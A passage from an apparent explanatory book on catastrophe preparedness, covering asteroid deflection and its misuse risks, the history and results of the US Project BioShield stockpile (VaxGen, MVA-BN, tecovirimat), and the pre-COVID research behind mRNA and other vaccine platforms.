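These figures are rough. The factor of three does not apply if less than about one orbit remains, and mission planners would want more than one radius because the Earth's gravity pulls passing objects inwards. Even so, the search is worth more than a bigger rocket, because an asteroid found 50 years ahead needs a fiftieth of the push it would need with one year's notice.

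Size matters even more than time, because mass increases with the cube of the width. An asteroid 300 metres wide with the same density as Dimorphos would have about eight times its mass. DART would change its speed by only about a third of a millimetre a second, so it would have to hit the asteroid almost two centuries before the predicted collision with Earth. In practice, engineers would send a heavier spacecraft or several spacecraft, or explode a nuclear weapon nearby.

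Building and flying the spacecraft takes up part of any warning time. DART took more than four years from the start of its preliminary design to its launch, and then ten months to reach its target. The Washington Times reported that no deflection spacecraft was ready in February 2026. In 2025, NASA had no deflection mission planned after NEO Surveyor. A discovery ten years before impact might therefore leave only five years for the push to take effect.

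A small asteroid is much easier to move but also easier to break. Later measurements with the Webb space telescope put 2024 YR4 at about 60 metres across. If it is as dense as Dimorphos, it has a sixteenth of the mass, so a similar impact would change its speed by about 43 millimetres a second. Four years later, it would be some 16,000 kilometres off its original course, enough to miss Earth comfortably. But its gravity is so weak that a pebble leaving the surface at about 35 millimetres a second would never fall back, so such a violent collision might well shatter it.

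Some recent asteroids were not detected early enough for a spacecraft to deflect them. Astronomers discovered 2019 OK, which was between 60 and 130 metres wide, in July 2019, on the day it passed well inside the Moon's orbit. They found 2020 LD only after it had passed. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, an impact by 2020 LD would have released as much energy as 200 megatons of TNT and flattened buildings more than 20 kilometres away. In February 2013, an 18-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. It came from the direction of the Sun, and nobody detected it beforehand. With a few days' notice, people could at least have stayed away from windows. For small asteroids, a telescope and an evacuation plan may be a better investment than a spacecraft.

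### Could someone aim an asteroid at the Earth?

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that deflection technology might be more dangerous than the asteroids, because anyone able to steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so an attacker would have many to choose from. A natural impact large enough to threaten civilisation is so unlikely in any one century that even a small chance of misuse by a reckless leader could be the greater risk. They recommended searching for asteroids but postponing the development of deflection technology until a search found one that needed deflecting.

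The second study that Congress requested, on how to stop asteroids, drew in nuclear weapons scientists who were looking for new work at the end of the Cold War. Some of them proposed nuclear interceptors.

One reply is that aiming an asteroid at the Earth is far harder than making it miss. Protecting the Earth requires moving an asteroid only a few thousand kilometres, and either direction along its orbit may do. An attacker has to move one by exactly the right amount, which is usually much more. Suppose an asteroid the size of Dimorphos is due to pass at the distance of the Moon, 384,000 kilometres away. A spacecraft like DART, hitting it ten years ahead, would shift it by 2,600 kilometres, so an attacker would need about 150 of them, all perfectly aimed. Hitting a particular country would be harder still.

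Critics also point out that a government wanting to destroy cities can already do so with nuclear missiles, which arrive in half an hour. An asteroid would take years, during which other countries could notice the change in its orbit and try to push it back.

These replies work well against concerns about spacecraft like DART. They are weaker against Sagan and Ostro's fear that someone who could not be deterred would control a much more powerful technology. A large asteroid could do more harm than any nuclear arsenal, and a better catalogue would help an attacker find one that needed only a small push to hit Earth.

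The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart has raised a more practical problem, which remains however difficult it is for attackers to misuse the technology. A deflection moves the predicted point of impact gradually across the Earth's surface until it passes the edge. If the mission fails halfway, the asteroid may hit a country that was never in danger, so governments would have to agree beforehand on who takes that risk.

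Governments have roughly followed Sagan and Ostro's advice, though not necessarily because of it. They have searched for asteroids for decades, tested deflection once on an asteroid that could not threaten the Earth, and built no standing fleet of interceptors. This approach is sensible for kilometre-sized asteroids, because astronomers have found nearly all of them and governments would probably have decades to build a spacecraft to deflect one. It is riskier for asteroids between 140 metres and a kilometre across. More than half of these were still undiscovered in 2025, and the first warning of one could come too late to start designing a spacecraft.

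## Project BioShield and stockpiles against named biological threats

The United States keeps a store of vaccines and drugs for diseases that almost no American has. It started Project BioShield, its main programme for buying them, after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and two senators in September and October 2001, killing five people. Planners feared something much larger, such as a cloud of anthrax over a city or the return of smallpox, which the World Health Organization had declared eradicated in 1980.

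### Why companies would not make the drugs

A drug company normally recovers its costs by selling to patients, but there are no smallpox patients. The only likely customer for a smallpox drug is a government preparing for an attack that may never come, and that government may lose interest before the drug is ready.

Suppose a company spends $400 million on such a drug, and the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year. Over twenty years, roughly the life of a patent, the chance of an attack, and so of any sales, is about 18 per cent. To break even on average, the company would have to earn about $2.2 billion in sales if one occurred, even ignoring interest.

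A drug company could not rely on charging a high price in an emergency. In October 2001 the US health secretary threatened to let other firms make Cipro, an antibiotic that works against anthrax, and its manufacturer, Bayer, cut the government's price by nearly half. A company that had seen this would probably prefer developing drugs for heart disease to developing them for biological threats.

### A guaranteed buyer

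President Bush signed the Project BioShield Act on 21 July 2004. *Project BioShield* (Gottron, 2008), a briefing for Congress, lists the act's three main provisions, which relaxed the procedures for some research spending, guaranteed a government market for new medical countermeasures, and permitted the emergency use of unapproved ones. Congress had already set aside $5.6 billion to last until 2013. No more than $3.4 billion of this was available in the first five years, according to the health department's *Project BioShield Funding*.

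A purchase went through these steps:

1. The Department of Homeland Security formally finds that an agent, such as anthrax, is a material threat to the American population.
2. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decides whether the agent would endanger public health and what countermeasure the country needs.
3. The two departments propose a purchase. If the president approves, they tell potential suppliers what they want.
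4. HHS picks a product, and the president approves again. In October 2004 Bush handed his part of the process to the White House budget director.
5. HHS signs a contract in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, the product may still need up to ten more years of development.
6. The company delivers, and HHS pays. The original Act allowed only a small advance.

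The Project BioShield Act removed the risk that nobody would buy a successful product, but companies still bore the risk that the product would fail and paid most of the costs of developing it.

The emergency provision lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, authorise a product it has not yet licensed once HHS has declared an emergency. The FDA must conclude that the product may be effective, that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and that there is no adequate approved alternative. This has been the most widely useful part of the Act, because the government doesn't need to have bought the product years earlier. The FDA used it in December 2020 for the first COVID-19 vaccines.

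### Approval from animal data

Nobody can run an ordinary trial of a smallpox drug, because there are no patients and infecting volunteers would be unethical. Since 2002 the FDA has had an alternative called the Animal Rule. A company shows that the drug works in well-studied animal models of the disease, then gives it to healthy people to check that it is safe and measure how much reaches the blood. It then chooses a human dose that should match the exposure that protected the animals.

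Tecovirimat, an antiviral that the American company SIGA sells as TPOXX, took this route. It blocks a protein that the smallpox virus and its relatives need to spread from cell to cell. The FDA approved the drug for smallpox in 2018. According to *From neglected to notoriety*, a review of mpox research, the evidence was mainly four studies in monkeys with otherwise lethal infections, plus safety data from 359 healthy adults.

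The monkeys used to test tecovirimat had monkeypox, now called mpox. Using the drug against smallpox therefore meant assuming that the results would hold in people and against a different virus. In January 2022 European regulators approved tecovirimat for mpox as well, which required only the first assumption, and an mpox outbreak put that assumption to the test within months.

### Why the first contract failed

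In November 2004 HHS awarded the first BioShield contract to VaxGen, a small Californian company whose HIV vaccine had failed in trials the year before. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, about a sixth of the reserve. The licensed vaccine, BioThrax, was an old product that then required six injections over eighteen months. VaxGen's version used a single purified anthrax protein. Pink Sheet's *Anthrax Vaccine Is HHS' First Contract Award Under Project BioShield* reports that VaxGen had three years to deliver and that the deal depended on the FDA clearing the vaccine for emergency use.

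The vaccine was still in early trials when HHS signed the contract. In late 2006 the FDA stopped VaxGen from starting its second mid-stage trial because of doubts about the vaccine's stability. HHS had set 18 December as the deadline for starting the trial. An HHS spokesman told BioWorld that "the clinical hold was our first signal" that VaxGen would miss it. HHS cancelled the contract on 19 December.

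The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that confusion over what the vaccine had to achieve had significantly reduced VaxGen's ability to meet its deadlines. VaxGen complained that HHS had also raised the standard its vaccine had to meet by buying BioThrax as a stopgap. This is plausible, since a new vaccine is harder to justify for emergency use when a licensed one is already in stock. Nearly a year after the cancellation, HHS was planning to order another vaccine of the same type and still had not analysed what went wrong.

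VaxGen agreed to a schedule it could not meet, but HHS had also used a contract meant for buying finished vaccine to get one developed. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* points out that BioShield was supposed to attract large drug companies but had attracted small ones like VaxGen. A large company could have paid for a delayed trial from its other sales, whereas VaxGen had few other sources of money and would be paid only when it delivered the vaccine.

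On the day HHS cancelled the contract, Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which was meant to fix this weakness. The Act created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS agency that pays for trials and manufacturing work between basic research and purchase. It also let HHS pay up to half of a BioShield contract as the company reached agreed milestones. The government would lose money on some products that failed, but a small company could survive long enough to finish one that worked.

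### What the money bought, and what expired

According to the Congressional Research Service, by around 2013 HHS had committed about $3.309 billion to countermeasures against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents. HHS still had no countermeasures for many of the agents the government considered most dangerous. Congress had also moved some of Project BioShield's original $5.6 billion to other work, including BARDA's research. BARDA's archived page *CBRN Medical Countermeasures Stockpile Building Programs* reports 17 products stockpiled against six threats.

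Two of the purchases were for smallpox. In 2007 HHS ordered 20 million doses of a new vaccine, MVA-BN, from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic for about $500 million. In 2011 it ordered tecovirimat for about $433 million, seven years before the FDA approved it.

Stockpiled doses expire, so the government has to keep buying them to maintain protection. At $25 a dose, 20 million doses cost $500 million. If a dose lasts five years, the government must replace 4 million doses a year, at $100 million a year, to keep the full stock. After ten years it will have spent another $1 billion, perhaps without using any of the doses.

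GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) warned that the anthrax vaccine BioThrax held in the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of emergency medicines, would start expiring in 2008. The losses could exceed $100 million a year, and HHS had no effective strategy for limiting them. The military was giving the same vaccine to its troops. With a shared stock, it could have used the older doses before they expired and left the newer ones in the stockpile.

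### The smallpox vaccine in the 2022 mpox outbreak

In May 2022 mpox, a close but much less deadly relative of smallpox, began spreading in countries where it had previously been rare. The strain responsible, clade II, has since caused more than 100,000 infections and 220 deaths in those countries, according to *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Most of the early patients were men who have sex with men.

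The 2022 mpox outbreak was probably the best test the smallpox stockpile would get without a smallpox attack. The United States had two vaccines it could use. It held more than 100 million doses of the older one, ACAM2000, but that vaccine contains a live virus that multiplies in the body and can seriously harm people with weak immune systems, and many of the people at risk had HIV. The newer one, MVA-BN, was a much better choice because its virus cannot multiply in human cells.

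But nearly all of the 20 million doses of MVA-BN had expired. When the outbreak began, the stockpile held only about 2,400 usable doses, enough for 1,200 people at two doses each. American officials estimated that about 1.6 million people were at highest risk. The government also owned several hundred thousand finished doses in Denmark, and enough bulk vaccine there for roughly 16 million more. It had not bottled the bulk vaccine because it was waiting for a longer-lasting freeze-dried version. This was a sensible way to avoid repeated expiry, but it meant the country had to ration doses that summer even though it owned enough vaccine for everyone at risk.

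In August the FDA used its emergency powers to allow injections into the skin instead of under it. This method needed a fifth as much vaccine, so a vial could serve up to five people.

*Evaluating the advancements and efficacies in pharmacological Mpox treatments* reports that, in a study at the Charité hospital in Berlin, one dose of the vaccine cut the risk of mpox by 84 per cent in people without HIV, compared with similar unvaccinated people. One dose did not protect people with HIV well enough, which is a serious limitation because they were more likely to become severely ill.

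The vaccine's role in ending the outbreak is harder to judge. American cases began falling in August 2022, before most people at risk had received two doses. Many had reduced their number of sexual partners, and some of those most exposed had already been infected. The vaccine probably did more to prevent a second wave than to stop the first.

MVA-BN ran short, but without the smallpox programme it might not have existed. BioShield deserves credit for getting the vaccine made, though its managers should be criticised for having so little ready to use. In November 2026 Britain signed a four-year contract for the vaccine to supply its routine mpox programme, as EconoTimes' *Bavarian Nordic Says UK Awarded It Four-Year Vaccine Supply Deal* (2026) reports.

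### A drug that worked in monkeys

Tecovirimat did much worse. Doctors gave it to thousands of mpox patients in 2022, and many reported that their patients improved. But most people recover from mpox without treatment, so these reports could not show whether the drug helped. Researchers therefore ran trials that compared it with a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing who was getting the drug.

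The PALM007 trial tested tecovirimat in the Democratic Republic of Congo against clade I mpox, the more severe form, and the STOMP trial tested it against clade II at 49 sites in seven countries.

| | PALM007 | STOMP |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults and children in hospital | Adults, mostly treated at home |
| Given tecovirimat | 295 | 275 |
| Given a placebo | 302 | 137 |
| Healing with tecovirimat | Median of 7 days | 83% by day 29 |
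| Healing with a placebo | Median of 8 days | 84% by day 29 |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.31) | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31) |

A hazard ratio above 1 means patients on the drug healed faster. Both intervals include 1, so neither trial showed a benefit, though a small one remains possible. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in STOMP the drug did not reduce severe pain or clear the virus faster either.

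STOMP let patients who were getting worse switch to open-label tecovirimat, but only nine of the 137 placebo patients did, too few to hide a large benefit. A more important limitation is that people with severely weakened immune systems received the drug in a separate open-label group, so the comparison with placebo provides little evidence about them.

Two more trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, also found no benefit. In March 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox.

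The EMA suggests that the patients may have received the drug too late. In one monkey experiment, 83 per cent of the animals survived when treatment began four days after infection, and 50 per cent when it began after six days. All the untreated animals died. In the human trials, patients started treatment on average six to nine days after their symptoms began, and even longer after infection. The timings aren't directly comparable, because the researchers injected the virus into the monkeys' veins, which is not how people catch mpox.

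PALM007 gives some evidence on this explanation. The hazard ratio was 1.16 (interval 0.98 to 1.37) among patients who began treatment within seven days of their first symptoms, and 1.00 among those who started later. Early treatment may have helped a little, but the difference could easily be chance. Even if it is real, a drug that works only in the first few days would be hard to use in an attack, because many people would not know they had been exposed until they fell ill.

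The trials also measured a different outcome from the monkey studies, which measured survival. In PALM007 only 1.7 per cent of patients died, about ten people across both groups, which is too few to show whether the drug saves lives. EATG's *The antiviral tecovirimat is safe but did not improve clade I mpox* (2024) compares this with a death rate of at least 3.6 per cent among all cases in the country and attributes the difference to hospital care.

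The EMA kept the approval for smallpox because it judged that the disease follows a different course and that doctors would use the drug in different circumstances. This is a fair reason to keep a safe drug when there are few alternatives, but a poor reason to be confident in it. The monkey studies failed to predict how quickly people would recover from the same virus, and using the drug against smallpox relies on those studies to predict its effect on a different one. The US government was still buying the drug in 2026. *Siga Technologies Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Griffin, 2026) reports second-quarter product revenue of $38 million, mostly from deliveries of the intravenous form to the American stockpile and sales of the oral form abroad.

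Nobody would have learned any of this without the outbreak. The Animal Rule allowed the government to stockpile a drug without evidence that it worked in patients, and the first chance to check came four years after the drug's approval.

### The masks that nobody replaced

The stockpile also holds ordinary supplies. During the 2009 influenza pandemic it sent out about 85 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air), roughly three-quarters of its supply. Congress did not provide enough money to replace them. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the stockpile had about 12 million unexpired respirators, while HHS estimated the country might need 3.5 billion in a year of severe pandemic.

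The managers had a limited budget, so they gave priority to drugs and vaccines that only a government would buy, and assumed they could get masks from ordinary suppliers. BioShield follows the same logic, which works if only one country suddenly needs more masks. In 2020 every country needed them at once, starting with China, which made a large share of the world's supply.

Replacing all 85 million masks would have met little more than 2 per cent of the estimated need. It would not have prevented the shortage, but it could have protected many hospital workers in the first weeks, while factories increased production. The masks had already proved useful in 2009, and the government knew exactly how many had gone. Replacing them, unlike developing tecovirimat, required no new science.

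### Are stockpiles worth the money?

The best argument for a stockpile is speed. People who inhale anthrax spores need antibiotics before they become ill, and American cities plan to distribute them within 48 hours to everyone exposed. No factory can fill an order that quickly, so the antibiotics must already be in a warehouse before anyone is exposed. Even the fastest vaccine platforms, which manufacturers can adapt to a new virus, take months to deliver.

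A stockpile might also deter an attack, since an attacker gains less from releasing a disease that the target can treat. As with Britain's gas masks, this is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Any deterrence would apply only to agents on the list. An attacker who knows that the United States has anthrax and smallpox vaccines can choose something else, so the stockpile may sometimes change the weapon without preventing the attack.

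BioShield's main weakness is its list of threats, which began with agents that someone might use as a weapon. The next emergency may be a natural disease that nobody listed, as COVID-19 was. A product bought for smallpox, which was on the list, happened to work against mpox, a related disease. The United States has had no smallpox attack, and no large anthrax attack since 2001, so the most expensive purchases have never been tested in the emergencies they were meant for. The government therefore has no record of successes from which to judge whether it is buying the right things, though the purchases can still be worthwhile, just as insurance is for a house that never burns down.

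How much a government should spend on a stockpile depends on the product. Antibiotics are cheap, work against many diseases and have to be available within hours, so the case for storing them is very strong. A vaccine for a single disease, with a short shelf life and no other customer, is much harder to justify in large quantities. Storing some of the vaccine unbottled is a reasonable compromise if there are enough finished doses to cover the months that bottling takes.

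### The programme in 2026

The core legal authorities for American health preparedness expired in 2023. On 24 November 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan and one other sponsor introduced a bill to renew them, according to her office's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). BioShield has continued because Congress still funds it each year.

Yearly funding replaced the original reserve, which in 2004 assured companies that money would be available for ten years. Since the reserve ran out, companies have relied on annual votes, so one starting a ten-year project now has less assurance of funding than VaxGen had. BioShield received $780 million in 2022 and $825 million in 2025, according to the industry group Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025), which sought $1 billion. The original reserve averaged $560 million a year, which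 is more than $825 million in 2025 dollars.

A pending U.S. House spending bill would provide $880 million for these purchases in the 2027 fiscal year and $1.06 billion for BARDA's research. In July 2026 the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that runs both, estimated that BARDA needed $13.7 billion that year, about seven times the bill's two amounts combined. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* puts the estimated need across all the agencies at $53.3 billion over three years, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat. These estimates are the agencies' own, and the covering letter to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) says that they do not replace the president's budget request. Prashant Yadav, an expert on the supply of medical countermeasures,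 told CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive plan of action.

The cost of upkeep is also growing. BioShield pays for the first purchases of a new product, and the stockpile's separate budget then pays for replacements. Two products have recently moved to the stockpile's budget and up to eleven more may follow, according to the consultancy Everglade's *ASPR's PHEMCE Multiyear Budget (MYB) for FY 2025-2029*. If funding stays at its 2026 level, the stockpile will be more than $4 billion short of its estimated needs through 2029. Each new product therefore adds to the number that the government may later allow to expire.

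How officials choose threats has changed less. According to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies still assess what an enemy might use, while other experts consider where a new natural disease might emerge. Officials then give priority to the threats that pose the greatest risk to national security.

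BARDA has also begun paying for drugs that depend less on predicting the right threats. In August 2026 it raised the prize money in a competition for broad-spectrum antivirals to $150 million. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) names nine winning teams, each of which will receive $2.5 million to work on either the virus family that includes dengue, Zika and West Nile or the one that includes chikungunya. A drug that worked across a whole family might also treat its undiscovered members, but the FDA has not yet approved such a drug for either family.

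## Vaccine platforms built before COVID-19

A government that stockpiles a vaccine has to guess which disease is coming. A wrong guess matters less with a vaccine platform, a production method that manufacturers can adapt to a new virus by changing one component. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, scientists had already spent years developing several platforms. Moderna in the United States and BioNTech in Germany, which partnered with Pfizer, used one of them, messenger RNA, to get from the virus's published genetic sequence to an authorised vaccine in less than a year.

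### How an mRNA vaccine works

Cells keep their genes as DNA and copy them into messenger RNA (mRNA), a short-lived molecule they use to build proteins. An mRNA vaccine delivers the mRNA for one viral protein. For COVID-19 vaccines, this was the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells. Muscle cells take in the injected mRNA and make the spike, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. The immune system learns to recognise the spike, and the cells soon break down the mRNA.

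Manufacturers make the mRNA by using an enzyme to copy a DNA template into RNA. They then purify the RNA and mix it with lipids, fatty molecules that protect it. To switch to another virus, they change the template. The same enzyme, equipment and lipids still work, because the RNA for a coronavirus protein and the RNA for an Ebola protein are made of the same four chemical letters in a different order.

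Proteins are much less uniform than mRNA. Each folds in its own way, and a manufacturer may have to develop a new cell line and purification method for each. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this typically takes more than a year, compared with a few weeks for an mRNA vaccine.

Changing the mRNA sequence helps only if researchers know which protein to encode and what shape it should take. After four decades of research, nobody has found a protein that makes a successful HIV vaccine, and mRNA does not solve that problem.

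### Where the parts came from

In the early 1990s Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to use mRNA to treat disease but struggled to get funding. One obstacle was that laboratory-made mRNA caused inflammation. She and the immunologist Drew Weissman noticed that immune cells treated laboratory mRNA as foreign but did not react to mRNA from mammals. Mammalian RNA carries many small chemical modifications that the laboratory version lacked, so they made several modified versions and tested them on the cells, and the inflammatory reaction almost disappeared.

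They published this in 2005. *The Pivotal Role of Chemical Modifications in mRNA Therapeutics* explains that immune cells have sensors that respond to uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks, and that Karikó's group avoided setting them off by replacing all the uridine with a modified form. In 2008 and 2010 they showed that cells also make much more protein from modified mRNA, because the unmodified kind activates an enzyme that interferes with protein production. The Nobel Assembly (2023), which awarded them the prize in medicine, credits these discoveries with removing critical obstacles to using mRNA in patients. Moderna and BioNTech both used a close relative of the group's modified uridine.

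Researchers developed the lipid particles separately, designing the earliest versions to carry DNA and then adapting them for small interfering RNA, short strands that can switch off a gene (*Nanomaterial Delivery Systems for mRNA Vaccines*). The crucial ingredient is a lipid that becomes positively charged in acid. Manufacturers mix it with RNA, which is negatively charged, in an acidic solution, so the two stick together. They then neutralise the solution, and the lipid loses most of its charge. After a cell takes in the particle, the particle ends up in an acidic compartment, where the lipid regains its charge and helps break the compartment open, releasing the RNA.

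In 2018 US regulators approved Onpattro, a treatment for a rare inherited nerve disease and the first drug to use this method (*Multifunctional Immunoadjuvants for Use in Minimalist Nucleic Acid Vaccines*). Onpattro works in the liver. According to *Revisiting the lipid ratio in lipid nanoparticles*, developers still generally keep mRNA particles below 100 nanometres wide, a limit they adopted mainly so that particles could pass through small openings in the liver. Particles in a vaccine injected into the arm don't have to pass through those openings.

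Unlike the modified RNA and the lipids, the spike design came from research on a dangerous virus. A coronavirus spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the original shape, but a spike on its own tends to lose it. In *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen*, Pallesen, Wang and colleagues (2017) reported a way to prevent this in the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which emerged in 2012 and has killed about 36 per cent of known patients. They replaced two neighbouring amino acids with proline, an unusually rigid one, at a point where the protein has to straighten to change shape. The altered spike kept its original shape, cells produced far more of it, and it provoked strong antibody responses.

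Corbett's team, at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and Moderna, also put this altered MERS spike into an mRNA vaccine. Two 0.1-microgram doses protected mice from an otherwise lethal infection.

DARPA, the Pentagon agency that had set up the computer emergency team after the Morris worm, started funding genetic vaccines in 2011, according to DARPA (2020), or in 2012, according to DARPA's *ADEPT*. It wanted to protect troops sent at short notice to places with unfamiliar diseases. Moderna received a grant of up to $24.6 million to develop mRNA that would make the body produce antibodies directly, rather than a vaccine. This led to a 2019 trial of an antibody against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in 22 healthy volunteers. DARPA wrongly calls it the first human trial of an RNA vaccine. The product was an antibody, and *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral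 Vaccines* dates the first clinical studies of an mRNA influenza vaccine to 2015. DARPA probably contributed to the COVID-19 vaccines less directly, by supporting Moderna while the young company learned to make mRNA that was safe to give to people.

DARPA also ran a programme specifically to stop pandemics, which aimed to produce a treatment within 60 days of detecting an outbreak. In rehearsals with influenza, Zika and MERS, its researchers found and manufactured antibodies in less than 90 days. In February 2020 they obtained blood from a COVID-19 patient, and in November the FDA authorised an antibody they had found in it, a month before the first vaccine. But by April 2021 resistant variants were so common that the FDA withdrew permission to use the antibody on its own.

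The University of Oxford had a different platform, ChAdOx1. It is a chimpanzee adenovirus, a type of cold virus, which scientists have altered so that it can't multiply. They insert the gene for a protein from the target virus, and the adenovirus carries it into human cells. Few people have been exposed to the chimpanzee virus, so few have antibodies that would destroy it. Oxford had tested the platform in people against several diseases, and in 2018 it began a small trial of a MERS version. Manufacturers have to grow the adenovirus in cells, which makes it slower to produce than mRNA.

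| Early work | Original purpose |
|---|---|
| Modified mRNA | Treating disease in general |
| Lipid particles | Delivering genes, and later drugs for the liver |
| Two-proline spike | A MERS vaccine, and readiness for other coronaviruses |
| DARPA's mRNA funding | Protecting troops from new or unfamiliar diseases |
| Oxford's adenovirus | Vaccines against many diseases, including emerging ones |

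People who were worried about pandemics therefore did only some of the necessary work. The same was true of radar, which Watson-Watt built largely from research on the upper atmosphere. The two-proline spike is the best example here of deliberate preparation, but by 2020 it had produced no usable countermeasure against MERS. There is still no approved MERS vaccine, as *Newcastle Disease Virus Displaying an Ectodomain of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus* notes. Someone reviewing the project in 2019 might reasonably have called it a disappointment.

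### From sequence to vaccine in 2020

| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Scientists release the genetic sequence of the virus | 0 |
| 11 January | US scientists add the two prolines to the new spike | 1 |
| 15 January | Moderna has begun making its vaccine for human trials | 5 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| 23 April | First volunteer receives Oxford's vaccine | 104 |
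| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin their large trials | 199 |
| 9 November | Pfizer–BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 304 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces that its vaccine works | 311 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises Pfizer–BioNTech's vaccine | 327 |
| 11 December | The United States authorises Pfizer–BioNTech's vaccine | 336 |
| 18 December | The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine | 343 |
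| 30 December | Britain authorises Oxford's vaccine, made by AstraZeneca | 355 |

The design took a day because it needed no new experiments. Scientists found that positions 986 and 987 in the new spike corresponded to the ones changed in MERS, and made the same changes on a computer. Moderna then started manufacturing while others were still testing the design in mice.

Those mouse experiments mattered because some earlier vaccines had made disease worse. In the 1960s, children who had received a killed-virus vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) became more seriously ill when they later caught the virus. Corbett and colleagues therefore gave some mice doses of the COVID-19 vaccine too small to protect them fully. When they then infected these mice, they found no unusual lung damage.

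Of the 343 days between the release of the virus's genetic sequence and the authorisation of Moderna's vaccine, 277 came after the first trial injection. A faster platform can't shorten this period much, because researchers have to wait for enough unvaccinated volunteers to fall ill. They got results in 2020 partly because so many people were catching the virus.

Pfizer and BioNTech randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 and over to two injections, three weeks apart, of either the vaccine or a salt-water placebo. Among people who had not already had the virus, there were 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group from a week after the second injection. The groups were almost the same size, so the efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent. Moderna's trial had 30,420 volunteers and gave the doses four weeks apart. There were 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185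 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 94.1 per cent.

Oxford's result was harder to interpret. Its trials in Britain and Brazil gave an overall efficacy of about 70 per cent, but some British volunteers had received only half of the first dose because of an error in measuring the vaccine. Efficacy was 90 per cent in that group and 62 per cent among people who had two full doses. A later, larger trial, mostly in the United States, found 74 per cent.

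All these figures are for symptomatic illness. When the mRNA companies applied for authorisation, they had followed the typical volunteer for only about two months after the second dose, so nobody knew how long protection would last or how well the vaccines prevented transmission.

### Which part of the early work mattered?

Several other vaccines lacked one or more of these parts, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what each part contributed.

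CureVac, another German company, used mRNA, similar lipid particles and the two-proline spike, but did not modify its mRNA. Its vaccine was only 48.2 per cent effective, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*. Karikó and Weissman's discovery may not explain the whole difference from Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, because CureVac's trial ran later, when new variants caused nearly all the cases, and each dose contained 12 micrograms of mRNA, compared with 30 in Pfizer's vaccine and 100 in Moderna's. CureVac may have kept the dose low because its mRNA was unmodified and a larger dose would have caused more inflammation. The company later changed other parts of the molecule, still without modifying the uridine, and in monkeys the new version produced about as many antibodies as Pfizer's vaccine. Modification was probably the best way to make a good mRNA vaccine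 in 2020, but it may not have been the only way.

The American company Novavax shows what might have happened without mRNA. Its vaccine contained the spike protein itself, with the same two prolines, and was about 90 per cent effective. But Novavax had trouble manufacturing it consistently, and no regulator authorised it until November 2021, almost a year after the mRNA vaccines. The delay fits Corbett's estimate of how long protein vaccines take, although Novavax was also a small company without Pfizer's factories and experience.

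The two prolines were useful but not essential. *Proscan* reports that most approved COVID-19 vaccines include them, but Oxford's vaccine saved a great many lives without them.

The University of Queensland held the spike in its first shape by another method, a "molecular clamp" made from two fragments of an HIV protein. The fragments could not cause infection, but volunteers made antibodies against them that triggered false positives on some HIV tests. In December 2020 the university and its manufacturer, CSL, abandoned the vaccine, of which Australia had ordered 51 million doses. It had produced a good immune response, but it would have undermined HIV testing across the country.

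Nobody had tried the Queensland team's clamp in people before July 2020, whereas people had been receiving Oxford's adenovirus for years. A small trial of a clamped influenza vaccine in 2019 would probably have exposed the problem while there was still time to replace the HIV fragments, as the University of Queensland later did.

The most awkward comparison for the new platforms is with a method from the 1950s that produced a vaccine about as quickly. The Chinese company Sinopharm made its vaccine by growing the coronavirus and killing it with a chemical, much as Jonas Salk had done with polio. The United Arab Emirates approved the vaccine on 9 December 2020, two days before the United States authorised Pfizer's.

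| Vaccine | Method | How it fixes the spike's shape | Efficacy | First approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Modified mRNA | Two prolines | 95% | December 2020 |
| Moderna | Modified mRNA | Two prolines | 94% | December 2020 |
| CureVac | Unmodified mRNA | Two prolines | 48% | Never |
| Novavax | Protein | Two prolines | About 90% | November 2021 |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Adenovirus | Not fixed | About 70% | December 2020 |
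| Sinopharm | Killed virus | Not fixed | About 78% | December 2020 |
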